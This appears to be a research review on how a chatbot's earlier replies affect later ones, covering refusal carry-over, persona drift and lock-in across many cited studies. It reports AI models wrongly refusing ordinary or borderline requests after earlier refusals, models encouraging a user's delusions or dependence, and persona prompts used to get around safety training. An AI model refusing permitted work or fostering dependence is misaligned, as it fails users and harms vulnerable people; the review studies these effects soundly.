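Matyas and colleagues wrote each theory as a series of steps for a small Gemma 2 model to carry out, then ran simulated people through the classic experiments. They were not testing whether a language model shows dissonance. Each simulated person had a personality and a set of memories, and a separate part of the program ran the experiment and described what happened.

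The Festinger version lists a person's current attitudes and beliefs and looks for conflicts with their behaviour. If it finds an important conflict, it generates three ways to resolve it, picks the most plausible, and stores the result as a thought that can affect later steps. Another version follows Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory, in which a conflict matters only if it threatens people's view of themselves as moral or competent. The Bem version identifies what kind of person this is, what kind of situation they are in, and what such a person would do, without looking for conflicts. A minimal version has none of these steps.

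In their version of the peg-turning experiment, the simulated people received $5 or $200 for praising the task, and a control group told the next participant about it without a script. These are the average ratings of enjoyment from −5 to +5, with 50 simulations for each figure:

| Version | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festinger | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
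| Bem | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Minimal | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Students in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |

The versions based on the three theories all gave higher ratings after the small payment than after the large one, as in the original study. The minimal version did not, and Matyas and colleagues conclude that the human pattern comes from the added steps rather than the language model alone. But the minimal version's ratings were 0.75 and 0.93 points higher in the two paid groups than in the control group. Like GPT-4o when it was told what to write, the minimal version seems to have moved towards what it had said, regardless of why it had said it. The payment may also have contributed.

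The close match with the human results is weak evidence for any of the theories, because Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations by hand until the expected effects appeared. In early runs, the simulated people treated the peg-turning as a form of meditation, or helped the experimenter out of kindness regardless of the money. The researchers added memories that the task was tedious and that $5 was very little money. The Festinger version also included a reminder that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it, which is much of what the theory is supposed to predict.

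Writing out the steps exposes gaps in the theories. In one run of the Festinger version, a simulated woman, Priya, found the task boring but agreed to praise it for $5. The program resolved the conflict by having her decide that $5 was reasonable for a quick favour. That relieves the dissonance without making the task seem more enjoyable. The theory allows either change and doesn't predict which will happen.

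The programs can also give different results where the verbal theories seem to agree. In another experiment, people learned they would have to eat a dead earthworm, waited ten minutes, and then heard they could measure it instead. In the original study, 80 percent ate it anyway. So did 86 percent of the simulated people in the Bem version, 78 percent in the Aronson version and 60 percent in the Festinger version, but none in the minimal version. These differences depend on how Matyas and colleagues wrote each program, so another team's version of Festinger's theory might come closer to 80 percent.

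The versions differed more clearly when the simulated people first wrote about a value that was important to them. In humans, this exercise reduces later attitude change. In the Aronson version it did so whatever the value, because it supported the person's view of themselves, but in the Festinger and Bem versions it worked only if the value helped to justify the task, such as helpfulness before a request for a favour. Researchers could test this on a chatbot by having it write about an unrelated value before the Putin essay, and comparing the result with a neutral writing task of the same length. If only the values exercise reduced the shift, Aronson's theory would describe the chatbot's behaviour better than the other two.

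## How an earlier refusal affects later requests

A refusal stays in the context like any other reply. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a character might get past a burglar alarm, and the chatbot refuses. The novelist then asks what a security guard does on a night shift. Refusal carry-over occurs if the earlier refusal makes the chatbot more likely to refuse this harmless question than it would be in a fresh conversation. Carry-over can also work in the opposite direction, where a refusal makes the model more likely to grant the next request.

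A refusal cascade requires much more than carry-over, because each refusal has to cause at least one further refusal on average. Carry-over also differs from effects within a single reply, where the opening words, or the reasoning before them, can determine whether the model refuses.

### How a refusal forms within a reply

A chat model that doesn't reason first has to begin its visible reply immediately. If the first words are "I'm sorry, but", the most probable continuation is a refusal. This is an own-output effect on a very small scale, because the start of the reply influences the rest.

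The position of these stock phrases also matters in training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small models on example refusals with a phrase such as "I can't help with that" at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. They then asked harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these questions, Llama-3.1-8B properly answered 39 percent when the phrase had come first in training, 58 percent when it had come in the middle and 60 percent when it had come last. All three versions still refused nearly all the harmful requests. Kim and Kim think the stock phrase teaches a model to react to surface wording like "blow up". Their experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't measure how the opening of a model's reply affects the rest of that reply.

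*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open-weight models that reason before they answer, using 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and then five answers from each piece. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

Suppose that, for a given request, one piece of reasoning always leads to a refusal and another always leads to compliance. The scores for that request have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall, but they don't vary once the reasoning is fixed. If the model had decided before it began to reason, fixing the reasoning would make no difference. Fixing it reduced the variation in all four models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model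 refused.

To find where in the reasoning the outcome was decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 requests for which different reasoning had led to opposite outcomes. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model write the rest again ten times. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. One opening sentence could lead to refusal every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led to compliance almost every time. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate another's reasoning may write text that looks like deliberation without using it to decide, but the two models also differ in size.

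The opening sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but had not written the sentences itself. So a sentence can influence whether a model refuses even if that model didn't write it, at least when the sentence appears where the model's own reasoning goes.

These requests were chosen because the outcome varied, so the results show what can happen in borderline cases, not how often it happens. A refusal that depended on one randomly drawn sentence still stays in the conversation for later turns. Since developers often remove old reasoning, the model may read the refusal without the sentence that led to it.

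### Runs of refusals without carry-over

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes an 86-turn conversation in which a model repeatedly refused to assess its own provider and that provider's policies but readily assessed other companies. The shared topic could explain all of the refusals, and Lee doesn't claim that one led to another.

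Some refusals come from filters rather than the model. These are separate programs that AI companies run to check a conversation, and they can stop a reply. Anthropic warns developers that after such a stop, refusals will continue as long as the text that triggered it stays in the conversation. A user would see repeated refusals, even though the filter is only reacting to the same text each time.

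Filters account for a large share of refusals in some products. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to Claude Opus 5, including harmless, controversial and harmful ones. A filter stopped 794 of them, and the model refused 790. Researchers using chat logs that don't distinguish filter blocks from model refusals will therefore overestimate the effect of a model's own refusals.

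### Nine models after a refusal

Jordan's main experiment uses the door-in-the-face technique from psychology, in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then makes a smaller one. In a field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues (1975) that Jordan cites, 50 percent of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 17 percent of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found a reliable but much smaller effect.

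Jordan had AI models generate requests from a template and kept 60 of them. Each asked for a negative opinion about a type of real institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about problems it has known about for years, and wanted a single pick. All were requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. Nine models from three companies received each request in four conditions:

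- on its own, in a fresh conversation;
- after a harmless factual question about the same type of institution, which the model answered;
- after a large request on an unrelated topic, which the model was expected to refuse;
- after a larger version of the same request, which the model was also expected to refuse.

The larger version asked for a ranking of every institution of that type, presented as objectively correct, with the added statement that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. Each model had ten conversations per request in each condition. Two judge models from other companies assessed each final reply, and Jordan counted a request as granted only if both agreed. These are the percentages granted:

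| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59.2 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 41.2 |
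| GPT-5 mini | 45.8 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 |

The figures for the harmless question come from a separate run, in which the rates for direct requests were within about two points of those shown.

An unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5. It made no clear difference on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lowered compliance on the other five models, by as much as 30.5 points on Haiku 4.5. Jordan concludes that the effect of an earlier refusal depends on the model family.

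But the harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models. On Haiku 4.5, only 0.3 percent of requests succeeded after either an unrelated refusal or a harmless question, so the 30.5-point drop can't be attributed to the refusal. GPT-5.6 sol was the only model on which compliance was more than two points lower after the refusal than after the harmless question. On GPT-5 mini, compliance was more than 20 points higher after the refusal.

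This comparison is imperfect because the harmless question was about the same type of institution and the refused request was not. Jordan points out that the experiment lacks a harmless question on an unrelated topic, which would separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of refusing. Jordan also doesn't establish why a harmless question matters so much. Perhaps a factual first answer leads the model to treat the conversation as factual, so that an unsupported opinion seems out of place.

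Some of the 16.8-point increase on Opus 5 after unrelated requests may come from earlier compliance. The judges found that Opus 5 had fully refused the larger version in only 57.5 percent of conversations, and in many of the others it had already supplied part of the ranking. When Jordan counted only the conversations with a real refusal, the gain from refusing a larger version was still about 34 points. But the unrelated requests came from the same set, so Opus 5 probably answered many of those in part too.

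Jordan collected all the conversations in August 2026. The companies could change eight of the nine models at any time (GPT-5 mini was a fixed version), so the percentages describe the models as they were that month.

### Clearer evidence from borderline requests

Jordan also tested six of the models on requests from public collections. Most of these requests look unsafe but are harmless, and the rest are controversial. For each model, Jordan kept only the requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes granted. On these requests, asking a harmless question first made little difference or slightly raised compliance, while an earlier refusal of an unrelated request lowered compliance on all five models with at least 20 such requests. Jordan's figures imply that, compared with asking directly, compliance fell by about 6 points on Haiku 4.5, 11 on GPT-5 mini, 17 on Opus 5 and on Gemini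 3.1 Pro, and 28 on Gemini 3 Flash.

This is better evidence of carry-over than the results on opinion requests, because an ordinary exchange didn't have the same effect. It is also the opposite of what Opus 5 did in the main experiment, so even the same model can respond differently to having refused. The estimates are rough because each model was tested on only 30 to 144 of these requests, with one conversation per request in each condition.

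The results still don't show that the model's own words caused the drop, because a conversation with an earlier refusal also contains the refused request. In this part of the study, that request came from the same collection and category as the final one. Two suspicious-looking requests in a row give more reason to doubt the user than one does, whatever the model replied to the first.

Researchers could separate these causes by inserting either a refusal or a helpful answer after the same first request. They could then test for commitment by attributing the refusal to another assistant.

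### What a refusal claims to cover

Jordan proposes that a model continues the policy stated in its previous reply, and that the effect on the next request depends on how much that policy covers. Suppose a model declines to rank every airline by safety culture because it would only be guessing. This objection applies to a ranking presented as fact but much less to a single pick offered as an opinion, so the model can grant the smaller request without contradicting itself. If it had refused to write a threatening letter because threats are wrong, the objection would apply to a shorter letter too.

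Some of the evidence fits this explanation. All nine models granted the opinion request more often after refusing a larger version of it than after refusing something unrelated, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically clear for seven of them. Most refusals of these opinion requests were based on a lack of knowledge. Requests in the public collections were mostly for usable material, such as instructions or code, where the same objection applies to a smaller version. No model was clearly more likely to grant those requests after refusing a larger version first.

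The proposal doesn't fully explain how refusals affect later requests, though. A refusal on an unrelated topic implies nothing about the next request, so it shouldn't change compliance, but compliance rose on two models and fell on five. Refusing to rank every institution as a matter of fact should also have left Gemini 3.1 Pro free to give an opinion, but it granted only 1 percent of the opinion requests after refusing that larger version, compared with 26 percent when asked directly. On Opus 5, compliance rose to more than twice the direct rate. The proposal can explain why a model is able to grant a request that its refusal didn't cover, but not why the refusal makes it more likely to do so. Jordan accepts that models must also have a second response to earlier turns, which differs between model families.

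Contrast between the requests could produce part of the same pattern. A request for one opinion looks modest next to a demand for a complete ranking that insults anyone who disagrees. This contrast would exist even if the model had never replied to the larger request.

Jordan planned a direct test of the prediction that Opus 5 would become more willing to grant requests it had refused for lack of knowledge, but not those it had refused as wrong. The main experiment couldn't test this, because two AI coding agents agreed that 53 of the 60 refusals were about lack of knowledge and didn't agree that any were about wrongness. Comparing the opinion requests with the public collections gives a result in the predicted direction, but the two sets differ in many other ways.

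The wording of the refusal may also matter. Opus 5 ended 90 percent of its refusals of the larger version with an offer to help in another way, compared with 66 percent for Haiku 4.5. In a separate analysis, requests that such an offer already covered were much more likely to succeed, but the link disappeared once Jordan accounted for what the request asked for and whether the model had really refused the larger one. To test whether the offer itself has any effect, Jordan suggests inserting the same refusal with and without it.

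### Refusals of ordinary tasks

Requests near the boundary of what a model will do are a small part of ordinary use. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, measured what refusals do to tasks that no model should refuse, such as checking a bank balance or listing files. They filled the conversation with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short inserted refusal, and then gave the agent an ordinary task. These are the percentages of ordinary tasks that seven open-weight models wrongly refused:

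| Model | No refusals | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Twenty refusals in a row raised the refusal rate on ordinary tasks to 14.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 0.8 percent in Qwen3-30B. Gemma 4 4B refused nearly 16 percent of ordinary tasks with no refusals in its context, so most of its refusals after 20 earlier ones would have happened anyway. As in Jordan's study, the context included harmful requests along with the refusals. Sun and colleagues didn't test the harmful requests without the refusals, so the requests themselves may have caused some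 of the added caution.

Earlier refusals can also make a model less accurate at using software tools. After 20 inserted refusals, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 8 points on one test of tool use and by 20 on another. The average declines across the seven models were 4.3 points on the first test and 2.4 on the second.

Several studies that Jordan reviews found that earlier compliance can also make later compliance more likely. Sun and colleagues had agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks and then gave them a harmful one, such as a request involving fraud or a breach of privacy. Their main finding was that all seven models were instead more likely to avoid doing harm after 20 tasks than at the start of a conversation. The rate rose from 24 to 62 percent in Llama-3.3-70B, and from 83 to 92 percent in Gemma 4 26B, which was already the most cautious.

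The ordinary requests contributed more to harm avoidance than the agents' own replies did. Across the seven models, adding only the requests to an empty conversation raised the rate of harm avoidance by 17 points on average, while adding only the replies raised it by 8. Sun and colleagues also kept the requests and replaced every reply with agreeable text such as "Sure, I can help." Llama-3.3-70B then avoided harm in 86 percent of cases, more than with its real replies. The figure was 80 percent with unrelated random text and 75 percent with empty replies.

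Some of this caution could be inactivity. An agent whose history shows it answering 20 tasks with a friendly sentence may copy that pattern and stop using its tools, so it can't do harm with them. This probably happened in Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on one tool-use test fell from 79 to 50 percent after the agreeable replies. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by only about two points, so inactivity can't explain much of its caution.

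After 20 agreeable replies, the models became less willing to carry out the harmful request. If they had been keeping to a general policy of agreeing, they should have become more willing. The result doesn't rule out a narrower kind of commitment, since agreeing to check a bank balance doesn't commit anyone to fraud. Sun and colleagues think that ordinary tasks bring out the role of a careful agent, which the system prompt alone doesn't fully establish, but they didn't test this directly.

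### Whether refusals can cascade

The rates for ordinary tasks allow a rough estimate of how many further refusals a single refusal causes. If the effect is the same for each later request, the estimate is:

further refusals = number of later requests × increase in the chance of refusing each one

For Llama-3.1-8B, one refusal raised the chance of a wrongful refusal from 0 to 0.9 percent. If that rate held for each of the next ten turns, about one refusal in eleven would cause another.

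Refusals cascade only if each one causes at least one more on average, just as an epidemic keeps spreading only if each infected person infects at least one other. If the average is 0.09, those further refusals cause another 0.09 × 0.09, and so on, for a total of about 0.1. If the average is 1, the chain does not taper off. To reach 1 over ten turns, a refusal would have to raise the chance of refusing each later request by ten percentage points.

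None of the seven models comes close to this level on ordinary tasks, where the estimates range from 0 for Qwen3-30B to 0.24 for Gemma 4 4B. Later refusals can have a larger effect than the first. The steepest increase in Sun and colleagues' results is in Llama-3.3-70B, from 1.1 percent after one refusal to 8.2 percent after three. That is about 3.6 percentage points per additional refusal, or 0.36 further refusals over ten turns.

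The true number is probably even lower than these figures, which were calculated as if the effect lasted for all ten turns without fading and may include some of the effect of the harmful requests. The calculation also treats inserted refusals as if the model had written them.

An earlier refusal can raise the chance of another refusal more when the next request is borderline. In Llama-3.3-70B, one refusal raised the chance of refusing an ordinary task from 0.6 to 1.1 percent, which is only half a percentage point but an increase of about 0.6 in log-odds. The same log-odds increase would raise a 50 percent chance of refusal to about 65 percent. Over ten such requests, that would add 1.5 refusals, enough for a cascade. The carry-over that Jordan found on borderline requests, between 6 and 28 percentage points, would add 0.6 to 2.8 refusals if it persisted for ten turns.

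Nobody has shown that the effect of a refusal persists beyond the next request, which is all Jordan measured. A conversation made up entirely of borderline requests would also be unusual. When Jordan repeated the harmless and controversial requests that each model had refused, only 2 to 15 percent drew a mixture of refusals and answers. Most of the others drew a refusal every time or an answer every time, so an earlier refusal is less likely to change the outcome. A cascade of refusals is therefore very unlikely in everyday use. It remains possible in a long conversation of borderline requests, though nobody has observed one.

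### The cost to the user

For the novelist who asks about a security guard's night shift, the added risk of a refusal is probably small. In Sun and colleagues' test, one earlier refusal raised a model's chance of refusing an ordinary task by 0 to 2.4 points. The risk is greater if the next question is harmless but sounds suspicious, such as which poisons a coroner might miss. In Jordan's study, an earlier refusal reduced the chance of an answer to this kind of question by up to 28 points. Nurses, crime writers, security researchers and others whose work often involves such subjects are likely to receive most of these extra refusals.

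However, a first refusal doesn't usually settle the rest of the conversation. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations between 14 models and users whose first request looked harmful but whose purpose was harmless. The first replies provided only 10 to 38 percent of the information the users needed. Once the harmless purpose became clear, the models gave considerably more help, even in conversations that had begun with a complete refusal. For 13 of the 14 models, the whole conversation provided more of the needed information than a single reply did when the purpose was clear from the start. Several replies can hold more information than one, so this comparison doesn't rule out a lasting effect of the refusal. But the models' readiness to give more help suggests that their first refusals did not bind them.

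The user still needs extra turns to clear up the misunderstanding, and some will give up first. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which compared ways a model could hold back, users reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help. The experiment *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were less dissatisfied with refusals that included an explanation. An explanation may also affect the model, since it stays in the context and states what the refusal was about. If Jordan's proposal is right, a refusal with a narrow, specific reason should interfere less with the user's next request than a vague one, but no one seems to have tested this.

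A blocked request can also affect later answers because of how the product works. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, Anthropic's app passes the request to an Opus model, and the conversation stays with that model unless the user switches back. A user who doesn't switch back will get answers to later, harmless questions from a model they didn't choose, even if neither model's behaviour has changed.

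## Persona drift and persona persistence in long conversations

A chatbot can lose a persona during a conversation, or keep one for too long. Suppose a system prompt tells it to talk like a pirate. If "Matey" gradually disappears from its replies over twenty questions about tax, it shows persona drift, a gradual movement away from the character that its training or instructions call for. Suppose instead that the developer removes the pirate instruction after ten turns and the chatbot goes on saying "Matey". That is persona lock-in, the persistence of a character or manner from earlier in the conversation after its original prompt has gone. (*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "relational schema lock-in", for a different problem, in which an assistant follows its old picture of a user over what the user now wants.)

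One mechanism could produce both drift and its apparent opposite, lock-in. As a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the context. If the model mostly continues recent text, it will keep whatever character the recent turns display and lose any other.

This explanation doesn't account for how drift starts. A pirate chatbot's own replies are full of pirate talk, so giving them more weight should keep it more firmly in character. Drift would have to start with something else, such as the user's messages or the model's trained habits, although the model could then copy its own lapses. If the explanation is right, both persistence and drift should also keep growing as the conversation gets longer.

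### An instruction that fades within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that detects French.

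In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B with different instructions, the model followed its own instruction less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it had never seen and could only pick up from the way that copy wrote. So at least some of the influence on its behavior came from the other copy's turns.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention decay, a fall in the share of the model's attention that goes to the system prompt. In the smaller model where they measured it, this share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, after a new message from the other speaker. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would fall steadily during both speakers' messages, and a 50-token prompt would receive 10 percent of the attention in a 500-token context and 5 percent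 in a 1,000-token one. Their explanation for the measured pattern is that the model's own words produce internal states similar to those the prompt produced, while another speaker's words introduce new ones.

This would make the user's text, and not the model's own, the main thing that displaces an instruction. But the measurement shows only that attention and obedience fell together, and Li and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis. They also tried restoring the lost attention with a method called split-softmax:

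new share for the system prompt = (old share)^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1

With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent, leaving 80 percent for the rest of the context. The model then followed its instruction better but scored somewhat lower on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and worked better late in the conversation. So extra attention to an instruction can strengthen it, whether or not lost attention had weakened it.

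The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own statements, because both speakers' earlier turns were in the context at every test. The models are also several generations old.

### The Assistant Axis

Even without special instructions, a chatbot has a default persona that it can drift from. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) treat the helpful assistant as one of many personas a model can adopt, and measure how far a model has moved from it.

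They worked with three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, using five different prompts per role. A judge model picked out the replies that really played the role, and the researchers averaged the network's internal states over the words of those replies. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally, then subtracted:

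Assistant Axis = average state as the Assistant − average state in the other roles

A reply's position on the axis is how far its average state lies in this direction, so a low position means the model is less like its usual assistant. To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues pushed the models' states along it. When told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that it was Qwen. When they pushed its state away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

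They then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits tended to keep a model near the assistant end. Models tended to drift when users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a distinctive literary voice, or pressed them to describe their inner experience.

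If a model's own replies add to its drift, its previous position should help determine its next one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest user message than on its previous position. They found that the content of that message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before.

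The figures don't establish this, because the researchers never tested the previous position as a predictor. Most messages in a conversation about grief are about grief, so the latest one is also evidence of what the earlier ones were like. A formula that could only distinguish therapy from coding would predict positions fairly well. Users also react to what the model has just said, so its earlier replies can influence its position by changing what users write next.

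One of their case studies is more direct evidence that a model can recover. A user's first message told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. The broker's replies were still in the context, so their presence didn't force the model to stay in the role. But by then the context also contained several ordinary explanations that Qwen had written, and these may have contributed to the recovery along with the user's requests.

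Lu and colleagues also limited the movement directly, with a method they call activation capping. It sets a floor on the axis:

new position = current position or the floor, whichever is higher

With a floor of 5, the cap raises a state at 3 to 5 and leaves a state at 7 unchanged. The researchers applied the cap in a band of layers in Qwen and Llama. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. In a replayed conversation where Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness, the capped model gave more cautious answers to the same messages.

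These results don't isolate the effect of the model's own statements. The cap changes how the network processes every token, including the user's. In another test, the position of a model's first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often its second reply was harmful, but the role prompt behind the first reply was still there for the second, so the prompt could have influenced both.

### Drift in long coding sessions

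Fifteen turns is short compared with programmers' sessions with AI agents. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 people, mostly on software projects, with up to 2,484 user turns each. At various points they copied the context, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and discarded the copy so that the question never affected the session.

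A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 is the cautious manner of a standard assistant. After a stretch of real work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". After meaningless filler, it answered that it had no personal preferences. The filler matched the real session in length and turn structure, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the content from the effect of a long context:

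drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session

One study tested 23 models on a single session of 1,242 turns. Drift ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 in the 22 models measured at 12 points, and was +1.00 in Kimi K2.6, which was measured only once. Seventeen of the 23 drifted by at least 0.30. Questions such as "Who are you?" produced very little drift, so the models had mostly changed their manner and not their stated identity. It is debatable whether a programming assistant should avoid naming a favourite language, but the four Claude models tested on returning a single command with no introduction also became less reliable at doing so.

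Drift did not consistently grow as sessions got longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 after one step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost none after five steps but reached 0.68 by the twenty-fifth, and Claude Opus 4.1 never clearly drifted. In a larger test of Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. It also persisted through compaction, in which the software replaces older text with a summary to save space. Across 169 compactions, the average change in drift was only −0.03.

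Shuffling a session or substituting an unrelated one produced about the same drift as the real history. The models seem to have picked up the manner of a working session from a small amount of text, with thousands of further steps adding little. This is hard to reconcile with an effect that grows as recent text accumulates.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. The main judge scored Claude Sonnet 5's average drift across the 57 sessions at 0.17, but another judge scored it at −0.12, and the consensus of five judges was 0.04. The judges agreed more on which models drift most. A later test found drift of 1.20 in Claude Opus 5, 0.16 in Claude Fable 5.1 and almost none in GPT-6, so some newer models still drift.

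Ding and colleagues also pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. This restored the model's position on the axis, but its answers didn't recover and their scores fell slightly. The axis and the questions therefore measure different things, which may be why coding sessions look stable by one measure and unstable by the other.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model's statements from that of the user's either, because the filler replaced both speakers' turns. Most of the 23 models were also reading a session written by a Claude model, so their drift is not evidence of how their own replies would have affected them.

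### When models talk to each other

A model's habits can develop further when no human is in the conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractor states, which are stable patterns of behaviour that conversations settle into whatever their topic. They recount a well-known case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely. More than 90 percent of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a pattern known as "spiritual bliss".

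Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the topic's average to make debates on different subjects comparable. Debates between two copies of the same model started from a shared opening but ended with replies characteristic of that model, whether or not the copies had assigned sides. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did.

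They then paired different models and measured how much closer together the two finished:

contraction = 1 − (distance when paired with each other ÷ distance when each is paired with its own copy)

Across 17 pairs of models, the two models finished an average of 23.6 percent closer together when they debated each other than when each debated its own copy. The gap shrank by 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but grew very slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

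The models often influenced each other unequally. On average, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 of the way toward its partner and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67, where 0 means that a model ends up where it would when talking to a copy of itself, and 1 means that it ends up where its partner would when talking to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

Changing the partner changed the model's behaviour, so the other speaker's text matters. The behaviour that stayed the same may not be due to the model's own earlier replies, because the same weights produced every reply and also make them similar. Debates between copies can't separate the effect of a model's own replies from that of its partner's, because both speakers write in the same style. Removing a model's own replies from its context would show whether it needs them to reach its usual end state, but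 Ko and Geiping didn't test this.

In discussions without assigned sides, each model's stated opinion levelled off instead of becoming steadily more extreme, which suggests that models don't simply amplify their own earlier opinions.

### A manner that outlasts its prompt

The clearest evidence of lock-in concerns how a chatbot relates to a lonely or distressed user. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, compares two ways of responding. The chatbot can direct the user towards friends, family and professional help, or it can present itself as the user's only support. Either response can be warm, so friendliness doesn't distinguish them.

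Chen used system prompts to give small open-weight models one manner or the other, then continued both conversations in the same neutral way. To measure the manner, Chen copied the history, added a neutral question, scored the reply and discarded it. The two versions stayed about 60 points apart on a scale of 0 to 100, and they remained apart after a generic system prompt replaced the original one.

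Chen also altered the conversation history. The gap remained when Chen shuffled the turns that had established a manner. Added turns that pushed the model towards a different manner had an effect only while they stayed in the context. In conversations of up to 36 turns, the gap stopped growing after about six.

The process could start without a special system prompt. Chen gave a model a generic prompt and the history of a conversation that already encouraged dependence, and the model kept the same manner through a neutral stretch. Histories from real emotional-support conversations between people didn't have this effect, because the human supporters had referred the other person to outside help.

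In short conversations, however, the models returned to a single default manner. The influence of a single claim fell by about 80 percent per turn, even though the claim was still in the context. Chen concludes that accumulated history persists like a fact, while one-off instructions and statements fade, and argues that a model that only weighed what remained in its context would not behave this way.

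Some of these results fit a model that imitates its context better than Chen allows. Deleting the system prompt leaves the replies it produced in the context, and such a model would go on imitating them. Cutting out text removes its influence under any explanation. The model can also renew the pattern by writing new replies in the same style during the neutral stretch, much as agents in a maze kept repeating an inefficient route after the inserted moves had dropped out of view.

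The results seem to fit a model that infers its manner from the whole conversation much better than one that increasingly favours recent text. A growing preference for recent text would make the two versions converge as the identical neutral turns accumulated, and the order of the earlier turns would matter. If the model instead draws on the whole conversation, a single statement is weak evidence of what kind of conversation this is, but a few consistent turns are enough to settle it. Drift also starts early in coding sessions, which fits this explanation, although the two studies measure different behaviour.

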